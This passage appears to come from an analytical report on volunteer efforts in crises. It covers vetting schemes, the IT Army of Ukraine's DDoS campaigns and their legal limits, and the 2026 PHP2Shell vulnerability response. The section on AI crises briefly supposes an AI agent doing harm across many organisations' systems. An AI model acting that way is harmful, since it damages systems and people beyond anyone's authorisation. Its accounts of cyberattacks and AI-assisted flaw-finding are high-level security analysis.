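A project can let anyone in, ask existing members to vouch for newcomers, or check people's identities. Nobody seems to have measured how long these checks take in a volunteer surge, so the days in the table are rough estimates.

| Entry rule | Days before a newcomer starts | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open entry | 0 | Nothing | Anyone who wants to do damage |
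| Vouching | Less than 1 for a colleague, 7 or more for a stranger | Most invented people and casual vandals | Trusted members who turn hostile or lose control of their accounts |
| Identity check | 1 for a document, up to 10 with references | Most banned people who return under another name | Hostile people using their real names, and very good forgeries |

Vouching is fastest when volunteers already know each other, as VaccinateCA's first volunteers did. It works only if the vouchers are trusted, because otherwise invented people can vouch for each other. The Linux kernel project encourages its regular developers to have a digital key signed by an existing member. *Kernel developer PGP keyring* requires at least one such signature. *Vouch* (Willison, 2026) describes a simpler tool that blocks contributions from anyone no member has vouched for. The tool's inventor wanted to stop a flood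 of worthless machine-written code.

Vouching would not have stopped Tan, because Collin would have vouched for him. Attackers can also target people a project already trusts. *Rust Team Members and Popular Crate Owners Targeted via Video Calls* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that attackers invited maintainers of software written in the Rust programming language to fake video calls, then tried to infect the maintainers' computers with malware disguised as audio software.

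An identity check would have made it much harder for Adam to come back after each ban. It might also have caught Tan, whom LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* calls a fictitious developer, most likely working for a state, though a state can produce convincing identity documents. Identity checks also create a collection of volunteers' documents that, if stolen, could endanger them in a war.

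LF Decentralized Trust, part of the foundation that supports Linux, wants to replace the kernel's current system with one that lets people prove they are real and unique without a central identity database. Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) argue in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* that the current system is neither scalable nor private. Their proposal would make it harder to invent a crowd of supporters like the one that pressured Collin, but it would not stop a saboteur who is a real and unique person.

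### Graded access

Different jobs in a surge need different entry rules. It is better to let everyone start immediately on work that can do little harm, and to use the slower checks only for people who need more access. The table shows one such scheme.

| Who | What they can do | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | Propose changes based on public information, such as a road or a published test count | Nobody can alter confirmed work, and one command undoes everything an account has done |
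| People with a record of good work and a trusted member to vouch for them | Approve strangers' work | Nobody approves their own |
| People who have passed an identity check and signed a confidentiality agreement | See personal information | They see a few records at a time, and the system logs which ones |
| A few people who know each other from outside the project | Publish releases, delete data or request takedowns | Two of them approve each action |

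Work given to strangers in this scheme has to be reversible and use only public information. Volunteers can delete a bad road from a map, but they can't take back a patient's address once a stranger has seen it. A public accusation of a crime can't be undone either, so nobody at any level should make one. Volunteers who think they have recognised a suspect should tell the police privately.

If a newcomer takes ten minutes over each piece of work and a reviewer takes one minute to check it, 1,000 newcomers working at once need 100 reviewers. A project won't have that many on its first day, but it can ask two strangers to do the same piece separately and accept it if they agree. It should choose the pairs at random. Attackers who control 1% of the active accounts will then control both accounts in a pair only once in 10,000 pieces. If they open enough fake accounts to control 10%, that rises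 to once in 100, so even the lowest level needs some limit on new accounts.

The scheme can also delay urgent work. In Haiti, many volunteers the organisers didn't know had to read personal messages within days of the earthquake. More people could have died if these volunteers had waited up to ten days for identity checks. The organisers could reasonably have let Kreyòl speakers start sooner if a Haitian community group vouched for them, while hiding the senders' phone numbers and keeping the messages off the public map.

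The two-person rule works only if both people have time to check each release. XZ had two maintainers on paper, but one was the attacker and the other was overworked. If a surge can't find two people who know each other and have time for this, it should ask its host institution to check and publish the release.

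## The IT Army of Ukraine

In February 2022 Ukraine's government invited anyone in the world to attack Russian websites. The volunteers' main method was the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods an online service with so much traffic that ordinary users can't get through.

The IT Army of Ukraine attracted about 300,000 followers within a month, far more than the crisis maps or pandemic projects ever did. Most soon lost interest, but a much smaller group kept attacking for years. The attacks disrupted many services, but nobody has shown how much they helped Ukraine's armed forces.

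### The minister's call

*The IT Army of Ukraine* (Soesanto, 2022) reconstructs the group's first months from public posts and hundreds of Telegram channels. Soesanto, a researcher at ETH Zurich, traces the idea to Yegor Aushev, a Ukrainian technology entrepreneur who suggested a volunteer cyber force to Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister of digital transformation, within two days of Russia's invasion on 24 February. Aushev was also recruiting about 1,000 security specialists at a defence official's request, some to protect power plants and water systems and others to spy on Russian forces. Those volunteers had to fill in a form about their skills.

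Fedorov's call had no such filter. On the morning of 26 February he announced on Facebook and Telegram, in Ukrainian, that "we are creating an IT army". He asked for developers, designers, copywriters and marketers as well as security specialists, and promised tasks for everyone. That evening he tweeted the call in English, which spread it abroad. All three posts misspelled the address of the Telegram channel where volunteers were supposed to find their tasks.

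By late afternoon the channel had its first task, an attack on 31 Russian banks, companies and government sites. It had no work for copywriters. Soesanto thinks they probably went to StandForUkraine, a separate group of about 1,300 people who worked on publicity and pressed Western companies to leave Russia.

The spokesman, who goes by Ted, had a background in technology but no military skills, according to Euromaidan Press. In an interview that Activeness reposted as *Ukraine's Digital Volunteers Are Redefining Global Cyber Engagement for Ordinary Citizens*, he recalls that acquaintances at the ministry approached him on the day of the call and that nobody had a clear plan.

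### An open channel and a closed team

The channel had 290,000 followers after about a week, according to Fortune's *Ukraine digital army brews cyberattacks, intel and infowar* (2022). It peaked at 307,165 on 26 March. Anyone could follow it, but only its administrators could post. On most days they listed new targets, and they provided simple tools for people who had never hacked anything. A separate chat, where people helped each other with technical problems, had about 3,200 members in June 2022, roughly 1% of the channel's following.

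Other Telegram groups copied the lists, sometimes within minutes, and added their own targets. Subscribers also suggested targets. In early April one of them proposed an obscure system that many businesses depended on, the state register of every bottle of alcohol sold in Russia. The IT Army made it a priority in May, and the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that producers and distributors could not ship their products for the holidays.

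A small in-house team broke into computers, which takes more skill than flooding them with traffic, and did not discuss this work in the channel. The team posted anti-war statements falsely attributed to company heads on the websites of the aircraft maker Sukhoi and the gas company Gazprom. In May 2022 it claimed to have wrecked the systems of RuTube, a Russian video site. RuTube was offline for almost three days and recovered from its backups within a week.

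The in-house team was hard for outsiders to join. An administrator told The Record that the problem of trusting volunteers "still haunts us". The Belarusian Cyber Partisans, who had already disrupted their own country's railway computers, offered intelligence and tools in March 2022 and still had no answer at the end of April. Some outside groups did join. IWPR describes one that placed advertisements telling Russians about the war. It joined after Fedorov's call and worked under the IT Army's central command but kept its own projects.

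Few volunteers had rare skills in any case. HackenProof, a platform run by a company Aushev had co-founded, asked hackers to report serious security flaws in Russian systems. It received 422 reports, all by mid-March, from 32 people. A parallel appeal sought reports of flaws in Ukrainian systems so that their owners could fix them. It drew 271 reports from 23 people by 8 March but only 20 more in the next eleven weeks.

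### Who gives the orders?

In March 2022, the ministry publicly took credit for creating the IT Army. Ukrainian officials have since said they cooperate with volunteer hackers but do not control them or give them assignments, according to The Record's *Ukraine’s IT Army keeps up attacks on Russia despite waning media hype*. The Australian Army Research Centre's *The IT Army of Ukraine* reports that the ministry now gives only non-operational support and that members lead the group.

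Soesanto thinks the in-house team probably consists largely of defence and intelligence staff, or at least has deep links to them. His best evidence is security-camera footage from a post office in Belarus. In April 2022 the IT Army used the footage in videos of phone calls to the families of Russian soldiers it accused of sending home looted goods. Two months later the Ukrainian police and security service used the same footage to identify ten soldiers. He also argues that no government at war would let a group like this operate without coordinating it.

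The footage shows that the two sides shared material, but not who was in charge. *The IT Army of Ukraine*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports a Dutch hacker's claim that 25 to 30 "generals" from the security service and ministries direct "colonels", the skilled hackers who carry out attacks. The hacker was involved in the group, but this is only one participant's account. However, NPR (2023) found that another volunteer group, Cyber Regiment, worked on targets that Ukrainian officials pointed out, which is hard to reconcile with the general denial. The state clearly founded the IT Army and probably worked closely with its inner team, but how much it controlled the daily target lists is unknown.

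### What the Cambridge team measured

Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, tested whether the volunteers were doing as much as the headlines suggested. The researchers, most of them at the University of Cambridge, collected three sets of data for the first half of 2022:

- 1.7 million DDoS attacks, recorded by a network of about 50 decoy computers that attackers mistook for machines they could misuse
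- 281,000 reports of defacements, in which a hacker replaces a website's content, taken from archives where hackers show off their work
- the IT Army's 441 announcements, with nearly 58,000 replies

DDoS attacks on Russia rose on 2 March and peaked four days later, with 1,135 victims in one day. Ukraine had its worst day on 31 March, with 1,293 victims. The surge lasted about a month. Defacements had risen sooner and faded within about two weeks. On the day of the invasion, Russia's share of the world's defacements jumped from 0.75% to 15%, but one person was responsible for 178 of that day's 194 defacements of Russian sites, so the jump isn't evidence of a mass mobilisation.

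The IT Army's followers lost interest too. Views, replies and emoji reactions all fell after the first few weeks, even though the administrators were listing more targets by May and June. Attack instructions posted on 9 March had 240,000 views, while those posted between mid-May and late June drew about a quarter as much engagement. Soesanto suggests that the novelty wore off, the tasks were repetitive, and followers could see the war continuing unaffected by their attacks.

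Vu and colleagues compared the lists with their attack records to find out whether anyone attacked the listed targets. Of 2,291 internet addresses on the lists, 707 (31%) were recorded as DDoS victims, many on the day of listing. Only 59 of all 3,845 targets matched a defacement, and none on the day of listing. Two defacers the researchers interviewed had attacked Russian or Ukrainian sites without joining the IT Army, and one explained, "I join fast and leave fast".

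The 31% is probably too low, because the decoys detect only attacks that bounce traffic off other people's machines and miss traffic sent straight from a volunteer's computer. Part of the measured decline could also be volunteers switching to direct attacks. But replies and reactions fell too, and those counts don't depend on the decoys, so volunteers did lose interest.

### How many sites went down

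*Assessing the Silent Frontlines*, by Yilmaz, Cetin and colleagues, looked at the effect on the targets. The researchers, from Sabancı University in Istanbul, the University of Kent and a university in Madrid, collected targets named by each side between November 2022 and April 2023. They tried to open each one about every 15 minutes for at least two weeks, from servers in Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey and Russia.

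| Result | 624 targets of pro-Ukrainian groups | 633 targets of pro-Russian groups |
|---|---|---|
| Down throughout | 25% | 36% |
| Down some of the time | 74% | 63% |
| Never down | 1% | 1% |

It would be easy to conclude that the attacks affected 99% of their targets, but the study can't show this. It had no comparison group of similar sites that nobody attacked, and ordinary websites fail now and then. Suppose a healthy site fails to answer one request in 1,000. Checking it every 15 minutes for 14 days takes 1,344 requests, so the chance of at least one failure is:

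**1 − 0.999¹³⁴⁴ ≈ 0.74, or 74%**

Most healthy sites would therefore count as "affected", and even more would if several servers were checking them. The 25% is also uncertain, because those sites were already down when the monitoring began. Volunteers may have taken them down earlier, but some may have closed for other reasons. Half of the sites on the pro-Ukrainian lists were reachable at least 80% of the time, and their availability improved from about March 2023.

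The lists came from six Telegram groups and a volunteer attack tool, so the results describe the pro-Ukrainian crowd in general rather than the IT Army alone. The results still suggest that DDoS volunteers could cause a lot of disruption, though seldom for long.

### Conflicting official figures

Officials on both sides have reasons to exaggerate. Ukraine wants to show success and attract recruits, while Russia wants to present itself as the victim of a foreign campaign. In spring 2022 Ukrainian officials claimed that half a million people had volunteered, according to The Record's *Fighting Russia with computers, not rifles*. Russia's foreign ministry said that more than 65,000 "sofa hackers" abroad regularly took part in attacks. CSIS gives 65,000 as an estimate without naming a source, but the figure probably comes from the ministry.

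In May 2022 Fedorov's ministry said the IT Army had attacked about 2,000 Russian "resources". CEPA's *Ukraine Volunteer IT Army Confronts Tech, Legal Challenges* seems to have restated this as an estimate of around 2,000 attacks. But one resource can be attacked many times, and one company can have several addresses that each count as a resource.

Later counts disagree even more. According to The Record's *How Ukraine’s volunteer hackers have created a ‘coordinated machine’ around low-level attacks*, the CyberPeace Institute in Geneva attributed at least 92 attacks to the IT Army over two years. The IT Army itself claimed to have affected more than 400 companies in one year. Business Magazine's *DDoS Attacks in Russia Double Over Past Year* (2026) gives a Russian government centre's count of DDoS attacks from all sources in 2025. *Cyber Threat Landscape of the Russia Ukraine War* (2026),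 by the security company CybelAngel, gives a figure about 500 times smaller for nearly the same period.

| What was counted | Number | Account |
|---|---|---|
| IT Army targets up to 7 June 2022 | 662 | Soesanto |
| Addresses and domain names in its channel up to 30 June 2022 | 3,845 | Vu and colleagues |
| Attacks attributed to it over two years | 92 or more | CyberPeace Institute, in The Record |
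| DDoS attacks on Russia by anyone, 2025 | 21,000+ | Russian government centre, in Business Magazine |
| DDoS attacks on Russia by anyone, January 2025 to January 2026 | 41 | CybelAngel |

CybelAngel probably counted incidents that hackers publicly claimed, while the Russian centre monitors networks and can record unclaimed attacks, but neither number measures what the IT Army did.

### Why followers and outages are poor measures

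Anyone could follow the IT Army's Telegram channel without taking part in its attacks. Its followers included journalists, researchers and curious people, and presumably Russians looking for warning of the next attack. Even a count of active volunteers would not measure the force of an attack, because one person can control many machines. An analyst at the security company Radware told Small Wars Journal (2025) that top contributors were each running nearly 350 machines, which means ten of them would have more machines than the 2022 chat had members.

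An outage is better evidence, but someone has to check it from inside Russia, because some Russian sites respond to an attack by blocking foreign visitors. A site can then appear to be down to a volunteer in Poland while a customer in Moscow uses it normally. Yilmaz and colleagues found that 12.6% of the Russian-side sites they could check this way restricted foreign access some of the time, and another 4.5% always did.

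Even a real outage may not matter to the Russian army. The IT Army said that an attack on a fare-payment system in March 2024 stopped some passengers in Moscow and Kazan from paying with their travel cards or topping them up. In January 2025 an attack it claimed made some car parks in Krasnodar free. Incidents like these cost companies money and annoy the public, but they don't stop Russian forces from fighting. To measure a military effect, researchers would need to know whether supplies arrived late, whether commanders lost contact with their troops, or how many Russian engineers had to leave other war work to defend websites. Nobody has published such figures.

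The IT Army says it now helps with drone strikes. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s IT Army now aids drone strikes on Russian oil refineries* (2024), Ted, from the group, describes attacks on security cameras during long-range drone raids. Disabling cameras at the right moment could help a drone get through, so the claim is plausible. But it comes from the group itself, and an outsider can't tell whether a drone that reached its target would have done so anyway.

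### From a crowd to a core

The channel had lost almost 48,000 followers by June 2022 and was down to 170,000 in August 2023. Meanwhile the group made taking part easier by automating much of the work, so that a volunteer could lend computing power and leave the machine running. A public leaderboard rewarded the biggest contributors. Ted told The Record that more destructive attacks would require the group to overhaul its operations, which was difficult with thousands of volunteers in many countries.

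By March 2025 the casual supporters had left and recruiting was harder, according to Small Wars Journal. But the Russian security firm F6 reported that the IT Army's attacks had risen sharply over the previous year. It said the attacks increasingly targeted regional internet providers, especially in Kursk and Belgorod on the Ukrainian border, and that these providers often had weak defences. F6 sells protection against such attacks, and the IT Army was publicly claiming fewer than in 2022. However, Radware's analyst, who works outside Russia, also thought the group was still active and effective. In 2022, Vu and colleagues had predicted that volunteer hacking would stay minor and was unlikely to escalate. They were right about the casual supporters but seem to have underestimated the volunteers who stayed.

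In March 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service honoured a group of civilian hackers for the first time. There is less evidence about the IT Army's activity in 2026. CybelAngel's short list of the most active groups attacking Russia does not include it, although a group that claims few of its attacks could easily be missed.

The best recent figures on what a persistent volunteer force achieves come from NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that recruits people to attack European websites by presenting the attacks as a patriotic online game. According to The Insider, researchers analysed the commands it sent to volunteers' machines from 2023 to 2026. The monthly average rose from about 6,300 commands to 7,708 after July 2025, but only about 300 attacks a month made a site unavailable. When the group attacked Danish government and party websites during an election campaign, most recovered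 quickly and the vote was not disrupted, as The Moscow Times' *Pro-Russian Hacker Group Gamifies Cyberattacks on Europe With Crypto Rewards* (2026) reports.

### Legal risks for volunteers

The laws of war protect civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or to cause death, injury or destruction. The harm must follow directly from the act. The act must also be designed to cause that harm in support of one side and at the other's expense, whatever the person's motives.

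A volunteer who floods a food-delivery site with traffic probably fails the first condition and so keeps her protection. One who disables cameras during a drone strike probably meets all three and loses it. The more useful volunteers are to the army, the more likely they are to become lawful targets. This matters far more to a volunteer in Kharkiv than to one in Toronto. In March 2022 Russia announced that it would strike buildings in Kyiv that it said were the source of "information attacks", and Soesanto reports that it hit them the next day. Those buildings belonged to the state, but the strikes show that an army may respond to online operations with missiles.

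Civilian hackers also lack the legal immunity that soldiers have for ordinary acts of war, so Russia could prosecute any it captured. Volunteers in other countries may be breaking local law. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to impair a computer without authorisation, and American federal law has similar offences. Neither country's law exempts private citizens who support a friendly country. The IT Army did little to encourage caution among its followers. In May 2022 its website advertised a partnership with a commercial service that sold DDoS attacks. That month American authorities seized the service's web address, and their European partners arrested a main suspect.

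Even defensive volunteers faced legal risks. When the war began, someone who looked for flaws in Ukrainian government systems could be fined or imprisoned for up to three years. According to Soesanto, parliament changed the law in April 2022, about seven weeks after HackenProof started asking for reports of such flaws.

A government that directs volunteers is legally responsible for what they do. This gives Ukrainian officials a reason to deny control whether or not they have it, and helps explain why they praise the hackers but deny directing them.

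### The Red Cross rules and the reaction

In October 2023 the Red Cross published eight rules for civilian hackers, mostly restating existing law. Hackers should not:

- direct attacks at civilian objects
- use malware that spreads by itself and damages military and civilian systems alike
- target medical or humanitarian organisations in any way
- attack things people need to survive, or installations such as dams and nuclear plants whose failure could release dangerous forces
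- threaten violence to terrorise civilians
- encourage others to break the laws of war

When civilian hackers attack a military target, they should do everything feasible to limit harm to civilians. They should also follow the rules even if the enemy doesn't. The Red Cross reminded governments of their own duty to restrain civilian hackers and to prosecute war crimes.

The leader of KillNet, a pro-Russian group, first asked the BBC why he should listen to the Red Cross, but within days promised to follow its rules. The IT Army agreed not to attack healthcare or humanitarian facilities, as the Australian Army Research Centre notes. The Ukrainian Cyber Alliance, another hacker group, was less welcoming. The full title of EMPR's interview with the group, *Cyber Alliance on hackers in Russia*, calls the rules "questionable".

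The ban on attacking civilian objects is harder to follow than the rule to spare hospitals, and it could rule out much of what the IT Army has done, depending on what counts as an attack. The Red Cross includes operations that disable a computer network, while some governments require physical damage, which a flood of traffic seldom causes. CEPA's account defends the volunteers by saying they choose organisations that support Russia's war directly or indirectly. But banks, tax systems and phone companies indirectly support the war effort of almost any country, so this test excludes very little. Soesanto calls the targeting of civilian infrastructure indiscriminate, citing online pharmacies and food deliveries.

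Ted says the group avoids harming civilian systems that people's safety depends on. In the same interview, the group takes credit for an attack that reportedly cut off internet access for 200,000 people in Moscow and St Petersburg, some of whom may have needed it to reach a doctor or a relative. CSIS also reports, without confirming it, that the IT Army broke into an electricity company in October 2022 and caused power cuts across the region around St Petersburg. If that is true, the group had seriously breached this principle before Ted stated it.

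The in-house team also harmed people without disabling anything. It told the families of Russian soldiers that the soldiers had died and attached photographs of the bodies. In one of the calls about looting, the caller pretended to be from Russia's security service and told the family "we know where you live". The relatives had not fought in the war, and some first learned of a death from the team.

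Nobody can enforce the rules on an anonymous group in another country. On 2 December 2026, while Russian strikes were causing long power cuts in Kyiv, hackers disrupted the website of the city's electricity distributor, which residents used to cope with the cuts. *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the hackers replaced the homepage with propaganda and a link to a pro-Russian hacking group's channel. The attack made life harder for residents without needing access to the power grid.

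### Spoiled intelligence and lasting habits

Volunteers can also hinder their own side. Suppose a Ukrainian spy has been reading a Russian company's email. If volunteers attack the company, its engineers may inspect their systems, change the passwords and shut the spy out, and the volunteers would never know they had caused this. The usual reply is that intelligence officers can steer volunteers to other targets, and Radware's analyst told Kyiv Post that the attacks serve as smokescreens and sources of intelligence. But coordination helps only with volunteers who attack only the listed targets, and the defacers in the Cambridge study chose their own.

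The Ukrainian Cyber Alliance considered the effort wasted. Its representative told EMPR that he saw no point in interfering with a website for two or three hours, even the Kremlin's, and that noisy DDoS campaigns made it hard for experts to see what was going on. The objection about wasted effort is persuasive for a single brief outage but weaker for sustained attacks on a payment system or internet provider, where each hour offline does damage.

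CSIS warns that the IT Army may have given thousands of people the means to attack others later for worse reasons. The added danger is probably small, since most volunteers ran ready-made programs for a few weeks and learned little. Vu and colleagues also note that anyone could already buy DDoS attacks for as little as five dollars a month. The few hundred or few thousand volunteers who stayed for years are a more serious concern because they have experience, machines and contacts. The Australian Army Research Centre asks whether such a force should disband after a war or join a formal organisation with proper oversight.

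The IT Army may also set a precedent that lasts beyond the war. When Russian nationalists attacked Estonian websites for 22 days in 2007, Western governments criticised Moscow for failing to stop them. In 2022, Fedorov and the IT Army received awards at a European cybersecurity conference. Soesanto argues that Western countries were abandoning rules they had spent years promoting. Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion and Russia in 2007 was not, which is a strong reason to judge the two campaigns differently. But being invaded doesn't determine which targets volunteers may attack, and the next government to recruit volunteer hackers will probably also claim self-defence.

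## Which work volunteers could and could not do in an AI crisis

Anyone with a browser could find the websites that the IT Army attacked. In an AI crisis, the system causing the trouble may run on one company's computers, where outsiders can't see it. Volunteers' options would then depend heavily on what that company and the authorities had published.

No large volunteer surge seems to have responded to an AI crisis so far. Several events of 2026 came close enough to show which jobs outsiders did, which they could have done and which were closed to them. The conclusions below are inferences from those few events and the earlier cases.

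### Three kinds of crisis

In the most likely kind of AI crisis, AI models find serious flaws in widely used programs faster than anyone can fix them, and attackers use similar models to exploit them. A small version happened in October 2026 with PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites.

In another kind of AI crisis, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) does harm in computer systems belonging to many organisations. Each organisation sees a little of what the agent did, while the company that runs the agent may see most of it.

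The third kind starts inside a company that has trained a model much more capable than its last one. Somebody has to judge within weeks whether the model is safe to keep running or to release, and outsiders may not know that it exists.

### Five questions about a task

Volunteers in all three crises would face many possible jobs, and five questions help sort them.

- **Are the facts public?** If not, somebody has to vet the volunteers before they can start.
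- **Is the work divisible?** If not, a few people who know the system will do better than a crowd.
- **Is it checkable?** If not, extra helpers add to the experts' load.
- **Can a mistake be undone?** Nobody can take back a leaked secret.
- **Can volunteers finish in time?** A good answer is useless after the decision.

Some of these questions matter more than others. If a task is hard to divide, a host institution can sometimes take two skilled people instead of two hundred. But strangers shouldn't do the work at all if it involves secret facts and a mistake can't be undone.

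### Who fixed PHP

The two PHP flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the first signs to an audit in 2024. PHP's security team considered several fixes, but each risked breaking other people's software or creating new weaknesses. The team worked by consensus and couldn't settle on one. The work kept stalling, partly because nobody knew of a practical attack. The foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay a structural failure.

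AI made the problem urgent. On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began examining PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. The programme gave open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that OpenAI otherwise restricts (Krazit 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*). On 11 August Calif reported a serious attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause. The fix changed 390 files and took developers until 18 October. The foundation's staff worked on it full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock.

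A volunteer surge could hardly have written that fix. Few people understood the part of PHP that had to change, and the edits to those 390 files followed from one design, so strangers couldn't have made them separately. A public call for help would also have shown attackers where to look. The volunteers who did take part were already on PHP's security team, which mixes unpaid community members with developers the foundation funds. The PHP Foundation (2026) had also announced in May, five months before the emergency, a grant for a second, full-time security team.

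Volunteers mattered more once the fix existed. PHP's developers release source code, but many administrators install packages that somebody else has built from it. One of the main builders is Ondřej Surý, whose paid job is running engineering for internet address software at another organisation. Hindustan Times' *Ondřej Surý* (2026) describes him as a volunteer maintainer who helped speed up distribution of the fixes. PHP released the fix at about 13:35 UTC on 21 October, and Surý's first packages were out by 13:50.

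His packages also reached people the official release didn't. PHP's developers no longer support versions older than 8.2, but Esselbach (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patch*, reports that Surý published fixes for every version back to 5.6. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, a survey found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them (about 15%) with versions past the end of official support. Many websites therefore depended on work that Surý did in his spare time, outside his job.

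Other people wrote instructions. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that administrators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to check that it had installed properly. Mattias Geniar answered those questions in a guide that he kept updating through the afternoon. In *PHP CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619* (2026), Geniar says that AI tools wrote most of the guide and that every command was tested on the current packages. One entry warned that Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, had announced its fix before most users could install it.

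Surý and Geniar acted as individuals, using skills and audiences they already had. No organised surge seems to have formed to help hospitals, schools or small businesses install the fix, even though security researchers at Cisco estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems may never receive it.

If a volunteer could talk one organisation through the update in half an hour, a thousand volunteers working eight hours a day could help 16,000 organisations a day. If each of the 758,000 addresses belonged to a separate organisation, helping them all would take 47 days, which is far too slow. But many of the addresses probably belong to hosting companies, and one company can update thousands of websites at once. Volunteers would do most good by phoning the organisations that run their own servers and have no technical staff, starting with those where a break-in could hurt somebody.

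Volunteers would also have to come back after the first round of patches, because some fixes may be incomplete. In November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which remained because the October fix for PHP2Shell was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

### What the leak cost

The PHP team had planned to publish the fix and the details together on Thursday 22 October. Nearly 100 companies and software distributors had agreed to an *embargo*, a promise to stay silent until then, so they could have their own updates ready.

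On the Tuesday, the embargo broke in several places. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) lists an anonymous forum post, a leaked screenshot, a short video of an attack and a security company that publicly confirmed the flaws. Calif had published the video by mistake. The forum user didn't know about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Somebody in a volunteer chat room could easily break an embargo by accident while asking for help.

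PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day, but people still knew about the danger for more than 22 hours before they had an official fix. Many organisations shut down their websites while they waited for the update. *Websites uit voorzorg offline door lek in PHP* (Lahousse, 2026) names the Dutch government's login service, hospitals, a medication system for nursing homes and a Belgian school platform, though nobody had broken into them.

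The leak also produced bad advice. Daubois says the rumours were right about the problem's severity but wrong about most of the details. The setting people most often told each other to change applied to only one of the two flaws, the one causing less alarm. None of the public write-ups Daubois read mentioned the temporary measure that PHP's own notice listed first. One list of affected versions included PHP 6, which was never released.

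The leak did not cause all the attacks. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the leak. InfoQ's *全网恐慌48小时，拯救互联网的却是一个“无名之辈* (in Chinese) quotes figures from the head of Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the web's traffic. The company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the official release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours. Tweakers' *Cloudflare ziet 'miljoenen' PHP2Shell-misbruikpogingen sinds bekendmaking* reports that the total later reached millions. Most of these attempts followed the release of the fix, and many would still have followed if it had been released on the Thursday.

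Few attacks seem to have succeeded. *Cyber security centre warns PHP hacking situation could worsen* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the Dutch authorities were checking the first signs of successful break-ins abroad. A week later, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) concluded that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. So the leak's clearest harms were closed services, a lost day of preparation and a lot of confusion.

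One participant, Chainguard, which supplies secure software, deliberately broke the embargo by publishing its fixed version at 07:41 UTC on the Wednesday, more than six hours ahead of schedule. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, describes the dispute. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says that other companies had confirmed real attacks and that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case. Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation replies that those companies had seen only attempted attacks. Chainguard's version was publicly available, so an attacker could compare it with the old one and work out what had changed while nearly 100 other suppliers were still waiting.

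Adermann has the better argument about those six hours, since nobody had confirmed a working attack. But Lorenc has a point about embargoes in general. On 16 October, after a hint that something was coming in PHP, Chainguard found the flaw in one night by giving a leading AI model a basic instruction to look for serious flaws. If a rumour and a good model are enough, attackers can find a flaw without seeing any leaked details.

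That makes secrecy more valuable and also harder to keep. If each of 100 organisations has just a 1% chance of letting something slip, the chance that at least one does is:

**1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%**

Adding hundreds of volunteers before the fix was ready would have made a leak nearly certain. Volunteers should prepare quietly and start work once the fix is public.

### Cheap reports and tired reviewers

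Before the emergency, PHP's security team already had more reports than it could comfortably read. Daubois (2026) says in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that AI tools have made such reports much easier to write. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 other reports, about seven for every published vulnerability, because they were duplicates, didn't describe a real vulnerability or couldn't be reproduced. The share of useful reports was probably a bit higher than this ratio suggests, because several people sometimes report the same real flaw.

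A false report can take as long to rule out as a real one takes to confirm, so sending the team more findings would not have helped. If each of the 106 reports took three hours, the team spent 318 hours on them, about eight weeks of one person's full-time work over fifteen weeks.

The useful work is preparing security findings before they reach a project's maintainers. In The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), a paid engineer describes turning AI-generated findings into small test cases that anyone could run. The maintainers then only had to judge whether the result was a security problem. Skilled volunteers could do this too, but they would need vetting first because unpublished flaws are secret. For maintainers with no help, The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) recommends a quick reply saying that they have received the report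 and work in their spare time. This keeps the reporter patient, but the maintainers still have to read the report.

Scientists have the same problem with papers. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each person to two submissions a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv described the limit as a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers on narrow subjects.

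Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported. But October is a day longer than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. That is less than the roughly 3% a month implied by doubling in two years, so the limit may have slowed growth a little, or October may just have been an ordinary month. A limit per person can't stop the number of people submitting from growing.

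An organiser should expect both problems in an AI crisis, because thousands of well-meaning people will ask a chatbot what is wrong and send its answer to the same few experts. An interface body could require every report to include a test that someone other than the sender has already run.

### Checking 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October, a week before PHP's security team described its backlog, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. The release gave mathematicians a lot to check, but it wasn't a crisis, because wrong mathematics endangers hardly anyone. It was still good practice for a crisis in which a laboratory suddenly publishes hundreds of technical claims and outsiders have to find out which are true.

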